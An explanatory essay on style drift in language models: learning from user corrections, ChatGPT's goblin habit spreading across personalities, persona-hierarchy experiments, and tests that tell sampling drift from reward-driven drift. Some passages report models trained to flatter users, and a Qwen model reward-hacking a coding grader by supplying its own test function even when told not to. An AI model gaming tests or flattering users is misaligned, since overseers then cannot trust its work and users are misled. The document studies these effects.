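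A model can learn more from what users write than from whether they accept its work. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, recorded the code that developers at Tencent Cloud left in place when they moved on to another part of a file, and trained a code-completion model to produce that final version instead of its own first suggestion. The model's acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Each correction adds information from a person who has to make the code work, so the model isn't trained only on its own output.

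Users also correct models in ordinary conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way for a model to learn from the message a user sends after a response. The model calculates the probability of each token in its response twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message included in the context. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the added message makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely.

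For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. If one of the extra words had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and would have 0.1 after it, its score is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. If the user's next message is about something else, the scores stay close to zero and the model changes little.

This method used 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained corrections or other signs of feedback. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers and the score is corrected for length. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses in the same conversations lowered the score to 18.9, so the useful information came from the users' follow-up messages. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on every main test, but Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

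These tests covered instruction following, knowledge and general quality, but not sycophancy. The method can also change a model's style quickly. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. This is useful when a user wants a different tone, but the same process could teach the model to stop correcting a user who objects to being corrected. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

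### Keeping style stable

Length is the clearest case of a style that developers held steady. Han and colleagues made sure that their heart-predicting reward model had little preference for longer or shorter replies, and average length then changed by only 1% at the lower heart weight and 2% at the higher one. This didn't prevent the cheerful tone or the goodbyes. At the lower weight, the model didn't repeat farewells, but "bye" still became nearly three times as common. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

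For Meta's social chatbot, Nie and colleagues removed comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis. They also checked whether particular phrases or formatting were more common in the replies that annotators preferred, and measured them again after each stage of training. Average length fell from 52 tokens in version 1 to 45 in version 15, but other features changed more. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63% by version 8, and the share containing lists rose from 3.9% in version 2 to 13.2% in version 15.

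Meta also corrected specific faults. For example, its reward model gave higher scores to English replies even when users wrote in Hindi, so the company collected more comparisons and training examples. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it colder. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can therefore stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and still have a commercial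 reason to choose the version that users find most agreeable.

Tests for sycophancy, emojis and stock phrases also detect only the habits that someone has thought to measure. A list of habits to test for would probably not have included mentioning goblins, which ChatGPT later began to do unusually often.

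## How a rewarded style spreads beyond its original setting

Developers often train a model to behave a certain way in only one setting, such as a personality that users can switch on. All the settings share the same weights, so the training can also change how the model behaves in the others. The best-documented case in a deployed product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), much of the habit came from training one optional personality that was used for only one in forty of ChatGPT's responses.

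### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

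A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so the change could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. The company found that the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. This choice added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language that undercuts pretension. The part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

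Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how concentrated the habit was:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused it, because a prompt that asks for playfulness can bring out playful words even if training never rewarded them.

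### The reward that favoured creature words

OpenAI then looked for a cause in reinforcement learning. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

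Comparing rollouts for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins turned up mostly in tasks where every answer scored well. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because a response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The word would become more common whether the reward favoured it directly or favoured the playfulness that came with it, since the exponential tilt increases any trait that occurs together with sufficiently high rewards.

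Creature words brought an advantage in 76.2% of the datasets and none in the rest. The percentage doesn't show how many datasets there were, since 16 out of 21 and 160 out of 210 would both give 76.2%. It also doesn't show how large the score difference was, and without that, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how quickly the reward should have spread those words.

OpenAI doesn't explain what produced this reward's scores or say that they came from users' ratings. Users' complaints and records of their conversations with ChatGPT helped reveal the habit. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

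Before OpenAI published its explanation, people had guessed that a reward was involved. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted on the forum LessWrong just before the explanation came out, quotes the writer Scott Alexander's theory that a couple of human raters loved goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. A commenter later declared Alexander right. OpenAI's account supports the claim that training exaggerated a stylistic trick, but it doesn't mention raters who loved goblins.

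### From Nerdy to the other personalities

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it measured how often the creature words appeared with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which OpenAI took as evidence that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

The same proportional increase can correspond to very different absolute increases. If mentions rose from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates would have tripled, but most users would still rarely see a goblin. The model uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after "a little" in a Nerdy response can do the same elsewhere.

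The changes in the deployed product were much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.64 times as common under Default, so the ratio of Nerdy's rate to Default's grew about 24-fold. That ratio would have stayed the same if the two rates had risen in proportion throughout training. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have measured only one stage of training, and other stages may have affected the personalities differently. The prompts used in training may also differ from what people ask ChatGPT. Judging by their names, the personalities closest to Nerdy in tone changed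 most, which suggests that the habit spread mainly to settings where a joke would fit.

User reports also suggest that tone matters. A linguistics blogger wrote in *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) that the creatures seemed to appear in casual chats. The blogger had never seen one in Codex, and suspected this was because they always addressed it in an authoritative voice.

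A habit like this is easy to miss in a quick test. The LessWrong post reports that GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Ten questions about what it would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure also produced no goblins. The post treats such results as evidence against the idea that RLHF caused the habit. But a word that appears in 1% of responses will be missing from all ten responses in a set about 90% of the time. A question about creatures also doesn't test whether the model uses goblins as metaphors.

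One commenter on the post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour. After the model mentioned goblins and the commenter said they liked that, "goblins and tiny hats" appeared every other turn. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the copying from earlier turns that Meta's researchers suspected in their emoji test.

### How GPT-5.5 got its goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. A large drop was likely even if the model hadn't changed. If Nerdy's users had moved to the other personalities and seen goblins at the average rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their previous level. The drop therefore shows that the Nerdy setting had been increasing goblin mentions, but it doesn't show that the model had become less prone to them under the same settings.

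GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI reports that it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The LessWrong post quotes similar evidence from Arena, a service where people compare chatbots. Arena plotted successive GPT models' use of creature words in its own traffic and noted that it had not instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid them.

OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the tic from one model to the next. Rewarding a playful style makes the tic more common in rollouts, because some of the rewarded responses contain it. OpenAI then uses rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a model also learns the tic by imitation. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

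Training on an unbiased sample of rollouts should leave "goblin" about as common as before, apart from sampling drift and fitting error. Reusing rollouts can therefore preserve the habit after a developer removes the reward, but increasing it requires some further bias, such as choosing the highest-scoring rollouts when the scores still favour the word.

Moving examples from one setting to another would also be enough. Suppose 4% of Nerdy rollouts and 0.05% of other rollouts mention goblins. A developer builds an SFT dataset in which a tenth of the examples come from Nerdy, and removes the Nerdy prompt from them. The share of examples with a goblin is then

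0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.445%

Without the Nerdy prompt, a model that imitates these examples perfectly will mention goblins about nine times as often as the previous model did. OpenAI doesn't say how many Nerdy rollouts it reused or whether it kept their prompts, so this shows only how such an increase could happen.

GPT-5.5 also does not isolate the effect of imitation, because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but does not rule out that the model trained with the Nerdy reward. The reward may have influenced GPT-5.5 directly, in addition to whatever the model learned from its SFT examples. Still, a model can clearly have the habit even when users cannot choose the personality.

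### What OpenAI changed and what it left out

Besides retiring Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes address both parts of the loop, because one stops the reward from amplifying the tic and the other keeps examples of it out of later training. GPT-5.5's training had started before these changes were made, so OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban.

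PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, since an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but the changes to the reward and the data could help later models. A word filter may also remove appropriate uses of the word, such as goblins in a fantasy story. OpenAI published no goblin rates for a model trained after these changes.

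It also did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how much of the habit the reward caused. The account also does not explain why the model used creature words in the first place. A reward can only increase the probability of responses that a model already sometimes produces, so the words must have come from earlier training.

Ace Linguist has chat logs in which GPT-4o used "gremlin" on November 23, 2024, about a year before GPT-5.1 came out. "Goblin" followed in March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. The blogger suggests that the words may have come from Tumblr, where users often call themselves gremlins and goblins, and cites reports that OpenAI made deals in 2024 to train on text from Tumblr and Reddit. The blogger admits that this explanation is a guess and couldn't find out which models were trained on that text. Programmers'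 writing is another possible source. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters a user types.

One person's chat logs can't show how common the words were, but they suggest that the habit began before GPT-5.1, which OpenAI acknowledges is possible.

### A controlled test with goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to mention goblins to find out when a habit stays with the prompt used in training. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it resembles without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default persona should change that persona, so the habit appears under every prompt. If the training prompt brings out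 a very different character, the habit should stay mostly with that prompt.

The researchers taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, flattering users who propose an answer, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They combined each behaviour with each of 15 system prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play an angel or a merchant. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on every combination, producing 120 models. The goblin examples came from a model instructed to include the word when answering ordinary requests. For instance, its answer to a user who asked for the time in Perth included some ancient goblin wisdom.

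For most behaviours, Zhao and colleagues measured the narrowness of a habit as

rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of responses under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 percentage points. For reasoning length, narrowness is the percentage by which the reasoning was shorter under the training prompt than elsewhere.

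They also measured how far each prompt was from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They ran the same 10,000 web texts through the model with each prompt and with no system prompt, averaged the model's internal activations for each condition, and calculated the cosine distance between the two averages.

Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that the correlation varies between behaviours and that distance can't predict exactly how far a habit will spread.

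A correlation could also reflect some other difference between the prompts, so they changed the distance directly. They trained Qwen under a playful mentor prompt to respond as it would without a prompt, which cut the distance by 94%. When they then taught the model reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the habit's narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so being close to the default persona was far from enough to make the goblin habit spread.

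Earlier training on goblins had a much larger effect. In a two-stage test, the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the training under another prompt. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the second prompt:

| Goblin training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
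| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The narrowness of the habit fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points when the earlier training came first. Much of that fall is unsurprising, because the earlier training alone had put goblins in 46.4% of responses under other prompts. But the second stage raised that rate by 21.6 points, whereas it left the rate at only 0.4% in a model without the earlier training. Once a model has a habit by default, reinforcing it under one prompt seems to reinforce it under the others too.

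Training a model on one behaviour can affect how narrowly it learns a different one. Sycophancy had a narrowness of 7.4 points when a model learned it after default goblin training, compared with 20.7 points without that training, although the effect varied between pairs of behaviours.

### Whether this explains OpenAI's case

Nerdy is a distinctive persona, so the hypothesis predicts that a habit learned under it will mostly stay within that persona. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this, because their playful mentor prompt is the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblin training under that prompt alone gave a narrowness of 61.9 points. This result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that the habit spread.

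OpenAI and Zhao and colleagues disagree partly because they measure spread differently. If mentions rise from 1% to 3% with a prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates have tripled, so by OpenAI's comparison the habit spread in full proportion. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two rates, which grew from 0.99 to 2.97 percentage points, so by their measure the habit became narrower. In their models with no earlier goblin training, mentions were about 160 times as frequent under the training prompt as under others. In ChatGPT, they were about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy personality, so that habit was also concentrated. Because ChatGPT has so many users, even the small share that spread to other personalities would produce many goblin mentions for people to complain about.

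GPT-5.5 is harder to explain with a distinctive persona alone. The two-stage result may help explain it. The older chat logs suggest that ChatGPT already used creature words before GPT-5.1, so rewarding those words under the Nerdy persona could have strengthened an existing habit of the default persona. However, the first stage of the experiment produced mentions of goblins in at least 40% of responses. There is no evidence that ChatGPT's earlier habit was nearly that strong, or that a much weaker habit would have the same effect.

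Reusing rollouts is a simpler explanation because it doesn't depend on how close Nerdy is to the default persona. If a developer puts examples with goblins into general fine-tuning data, the model learns to mention goblins outside the Nerdy persona too. Both processes could also contribute. Fine-tuning on reused rollouts would put the tic into the default persona, much as the first stage of the experiment did, and later training under a playful prompt might then spread it further.

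The training methods also differ. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on responses that all contained the word "goblin", whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured the word, which was probably rare at first. A closer test would reward playful style under the full Nerdy prompt, then train one model with the resulting rollouts and another without them.

### Confining a habit to its prompt

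Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to stop a habit from spreading, which they call persona-preserving regularization. In fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL divergence of the original model from the trained one, without a system prompt

One method penalises changes to the model's default behaviour but lets it change freely under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this on goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which habits spread widely. In Qwen, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In Llama, mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. Mixing the original model's default responses into the training data worked about as well.

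The researchers tested a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, but on reward hacking rather than goblins. Qwen trained on coding problems and could pass the grader by supplying its own test function. Without the penalty, it cheated in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the prompt, even when instructed not to. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The usual KL penalty, which limits changes under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating but eliminated most of that gain.

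A penalty like this during Nerdy training might have confined more of the goblin mentions to that personality. It would not have stopped a later model from learning the habit from fine-tuning data full of goblins unless OpenAI had also used it during that fine-tuning. The penalty also preserves the model's default behaviour from the start of training, so a model that already talks about goblins would probably keep doing so.

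## How to tell the two kinds of drift apart

OpenAI could trace much of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward because it had the scores, the rollouts and several versions of the model. Someone with only the output can see that a word has become more common, but not whether chance, a decoding setting or a reward caused it. Researchers can separate these explanations by repeating the training, enlarging the samples or changing what goes into them.

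| | Sampling drift | Reward-driven drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outputs | None | People or a program score or choose outputs |
| Repeated runs from the same start | Lose different rare forms | Move the same way |
| Larger samples | Much smaller effect | About the same effect |
| What changes | The whole tail, according to rarity | The rewarded trait and others that come with it |
| Human text in every round | Lost forms can return | The shift weakens but remains |
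| Reward removed | No reward to remove | The trait stops spreading but stays common |

Reward-driven drift requires something that ranks outputs, such as a reward model, an editor, a filter, or an A/B test that decides which version a company releases. Finding one shows only that a reward could have caused the change.

The most informative check is to repeat the training run from the same model and data, changing only the random draws. Comparing two companies' chatbots can't replace this check, because they may share a habit that both learned from the same webpages or from each other's output.

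Larger samples reduce sampling drift, but a reward changes the probabilities themselves, so a larger sample only reproduces the change more exactly.

Under sampling drift, equally rare words are equally likely to disappear, whereas a reward can make one of them more common and another rarer. Unrewarded traits can spread along with rewarded ones, so the trait that changed may not be the one raters liked.

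### Ten runs from the same start

Suppose a word makes up 1 in 10,000 words of the starting text. Each round generates 100,000 words and discards the previous text, so the word appears ten times on average. A researcher does ten runs of ten rounds each, all from the same starting text, then does ten more with a small reward that multiplies the word's odds by 1.2 in every round. At b = 1, this reward corresponds to raters preferring text with the word about 55% of the time.

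After ten rounds without the reward, the expected count is still 10, with a standard deviation of about 10. With the reward, the expected count is 62 and the standard deviation about 40. These invented results have those averages and spreads:

| | Count of the word in each of ten runs, sorted |
|---|---|
| No reward | 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 21, 31 |
| Small reward | 8, 22, 31, 42, 51, 60, 71, 86, 108, 141 |

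Without the reward, the word disappears from two runs, becomes rarer in four and more common in four. With the reward, it becomes more common in nine. The reward cuts the chance of losing the word in any one run from 18% to about 1.5%.

A single run can't tell the two kinds of drift apart, since a count of 31 appears in both rows. By chance, a word like this at least triples in roughly one run in twenty. If the starting text contains a thousand such words, about fifty of them will at least triple in any one run, and those are the words that people notice. A researcher who picked a word because it rose should therefore test it in new runs.

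Comparing the words lost in two runs gives further evidence. Without a reward, each run loses about 180 of the thousand words, but any two runs lose only about 32 of the same words. A filter that removed particular words would remove nearly the same ones every time.

Now suppose each round generates 10 million words, so the word starts with 1,000 occurrences. Without the reward, nearly every run ends between 800 and 1,200. With the reward, the final count averages about 6,200, with a standard deviation of about 400. The random changes shrink from 100% of the starting count to 10%, but the reward still makes the word about six times as common.

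Adding human text lowers the word's expected count only when there is a reward. Without one, human text lets a lost word return, but the expected count stays at 10. With the reward and samples of 100,000 words, the expected count after ten rounds is 62 with no human text, 36 if a tenth of each round's text is human, and about 12 if half is. If the researcher instead removes the reward after the tenth round and adds no human text, the expected count stays at 62, so a habit that persists after a reward is removed may still have come from that reward.

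### Where the patterns mix

Like a reward, a low sampling temperature shifts every run in the same direction, and larger samples don't weaken the effect. In the extreme case, the model always chooses the most likely word, so a word with 51% of the probability is used every time after one round. Riis points out that this rule can change the outcome abruptly when two continuations are nearly tied, so repeated runs from slightly different texts may end up with opposite habits. Regenerating the text at temperature 1 without top-p sampling, and with everything else unchanged, shows how much of a shift came from decoding.

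Rewards can also speed up the random loss of rare text. Suppose a reward raises the share of a model's output written in a warm style from 50% to 80%. If a phrase occurs only in the remaining text, its expected number of occurrences per round might fall from ten to four, even though the reward doesn't penalize the phrase itself. The chance that the next sample misses the phrase would then rise from 0.005% to 1.8%.

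The two kinds of drift are hardest to tell apart when rewarded output is used as training text. Riis shows in Theorem 3 that a later model trained to predict the next word in such text recovers the text's next-word probabilities if it can represent them. Otherwise, it learns the closest ones it can, as measured by KL divergence. In tests, a trigram model and a small neural network both moved towards the same probabilities.

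If a reward has already made a phrase more common in published text, repeated runs that start from that text will all begin with the same raised frequency and then drift apart at random. To a researcher who didn't know the text's history, the runs would look like sampling drift. To find out which way the reward shifted the phrase's frequency, the researcher has to go back to text from before the reward.

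### Narrowing after one round of preference training

A single round of preference training can make a model's answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. They generated 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

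The summaries of different posts also became more alike, though much less so. The reward model alone doesn't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, the measures of wording and meaning showed no drop in variety across posts.

A stronger KL penalty should have kept the model closer to the fine-tuned one, but it reduced variety further. The exponential tilt doesn't predict this, which suggests training was far from the exact optimum. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short outputs better.

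*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrowing to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. The paper used two base models to measure how likely each response was in 6,874 pairs that raters had judged equally correct. On average, raters gave the likelier response a higher helpfulness score. However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and raters may have preferred the likelier ones because they were clearer.

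Under the tilt formula, a reward for familiar text acts like a low temperature. Suppose the reward includes the response's log-probability under the old model, with a weight of 0.5, and b = 1. If one of two equally good jokes was 10 times as likely as the other, it becomes about 32 times as likely. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates this weight at 0.57 and 0.65, but it uses the average log-probability per token, so its estimates don't give the strength of the effect on whole responses.

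*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues instead that the cause is the KL penalty, because it makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer one of them, the tilt raises that answer's share to 60% at b = 1 but 98% at b = 10. Raters' taste for familiar text could add to this effect, so the two explanations are compatible.

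Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model's output in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower the diversity of a model's output to bring it closer to that of the target text.

After preference training, much of a model's variety may still be available. *Verbalized Sampling* tested prompting models for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. People rated the variety of the jokes 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 for ordinary prompts. Such a recovery is evidence that the model has not lost its rarer outputs, because a prompt can't easily restore what training has removed.

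### Are different models becoming one?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that answers were alike both within and between models. They generated 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them by cosine similarity. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

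These similarity scores need a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that responses to unrelated requests have a median similarity of only about 0.11, so any two answers on the same topic look alike by comparison. For responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggests.

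Neither team has a baseline of human answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, but people have used that image since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but set the answers aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even if models really are converging, we can't determine the cause from the convergence alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination from generated text, and similar preference training could also contribute.

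### Changes without any training

Text can also lose variety when a fixed model processes it repeatedly. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences 50 times in a row, with each model seeing only its own previous rewording. The sentences came from the openings of 450 documents in book, film-script and news collections. When a model always chose the most likely token, it soon began to repeat itself. One Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

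Geng and colleagues also prove that passing two collections of text through the same rewriting process can't increase the KL divergence between them. Two groups of writers who use the same model to rephrase their work may become harder to tell apart, whether the variety within each group rises or falls. Rewriting doesn't change the model's weights, so giving it the original sentence again restarts the process. A model whose training had changed would behave differently from the first step.

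Search can create a loop too. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for Graphite Growth, a company with a prompt-tracking tool, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model reads webpages before answering. In each round, a model used a set of references to answer a question ten times, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which the researchers added to the references for the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers listed the same items, such as the same restaurants, or, for more general questions, when the answers in every sampled pair paraphrased each other. Questions collapsed in 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, but did not collapse when the researchers added no articles.

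Much of what survived did so by chance. In one simulation about the best Twitch streamers, a streamer named in half of the first answers ended up in every answer, while another popular one disappeared. Nine repeated runs on the same question kept different streamers. Sampling drift is expected to produce this pattern, and the samples were tiny because most versions of the simulation passed on only one answer per round.

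But the models also cited their own articles more often. In the second round of one version, they cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 7.4% of the human-written pages and 9.4% of the other AI-written ones. After adjusting for quality scores, their own articles still had an advantage of 26 percentage points. The loop therefore includes a form of ranking, although it favours whatever the model wrote earlier rather than any particular streamer. The simulations also left out the new human pages that real search engines would keep finding.

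### The dispute over em dashes

There are several competing explanations for why chatbots use so many em dashes. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, argues that the habit began with Markdown, a notation that uses hyphens and other symbols to mark lists, headings and sections. In this account, models trained on Markdown text learn that a dash separates units of meaning. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and lists but can keep the em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation. Preference training then makes the habit stronger or weaker.

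Freeburg had twelve models write short essays, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words without the instruction and 9.1 with it. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 9.1 to 0.2, while two Llama models used none either way. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate falls within the human range.

Differences in em dash use between companies' models show that something in development affects the habit, but not that preference training does, because the companies also use different training text. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model for which Freeburg could compare versions from before and after tuning. The earlier version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned one used none in 9,241. Tuning seems to have reduced the habit in this model, but four occurrences are too few to show much about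 its origin.

The writer Sean Goedecke has proposed that the em dashes come from nineteenth-century books in the training data. Another possibility is that raters think em dashes make prose sound educated. Freeburg also cites a post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged adjusting the frequency of em dashes in response to users' preferences. The post is evidence that preferences affected how often ChatGPT uses em dashes, but it doesn't show where the dashes first came from.

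Em dashes can also become more common without a reward, as they did when Liu retrained GPT-2 on its own output. Freeburg acknowledges that the Markdown explanation is hard to refute, because a high rate of em dashes can be explained by amplification during tuning and a low rate by suppression. A stronger test would use a model that had learned from very little Markdown.

### Choosing what to measure

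Entropy is good at detecting a broad loss of variety but poor at detecting a lexical tic. In the ten-run example, the rewarded word becomes about six times as common, yet the entropy of the word distribution changes by less than a hundredth of a bit. Entropy also depends on what researchers count. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the time metaphors they studied were as varied as 6.2 equally common comparisons. When they left out responses that offered several metaphors, the figure fell to 1.9. The share of the most common comparison stayed above 80% in both cases and shows more clearly how much one idea dominates.

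Measuring coverage of rare forms is better suited to detecting sampling drift. A researcher lists rare words or facts before training, then counts how many still appear in samples of equal length. The sampling formulas predict how many should remain, and a loss much larger than predicted suggests a bias in decoding or fitting. Measuring coverage would not detect a rewarded habit that leaves the rest of the vocabulary intact.

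Counting how often a trait appears can reveal reward-driven drift if researchers know which trait to count. They should count it separately for each prompt or personality, because an average can hide a large change in a small part of the traffic. KL divergence from the original model detects both kinds of drift and can reveal changes in traits that nobody listed, but it can't identify their cause.

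To help identify a reward's influence, researchers can score the same responses with reward models trained on different groups' preferences and see which traits only one model favours. Meta's version 12 showed a related warning sign when its reward scores rose on user traffic but not on internal traffic.

Preference datasets can differ widely on a single trait. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much responses agreed with users in three such datasets. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it was more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. Reward models trained on these two datasets would probably push a chatbot in different directions on such claims. If the chatbot's drift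 changed direction with the reward model, chance would be a poor explanation for the drift.

### An experiment that could settle a disputed case

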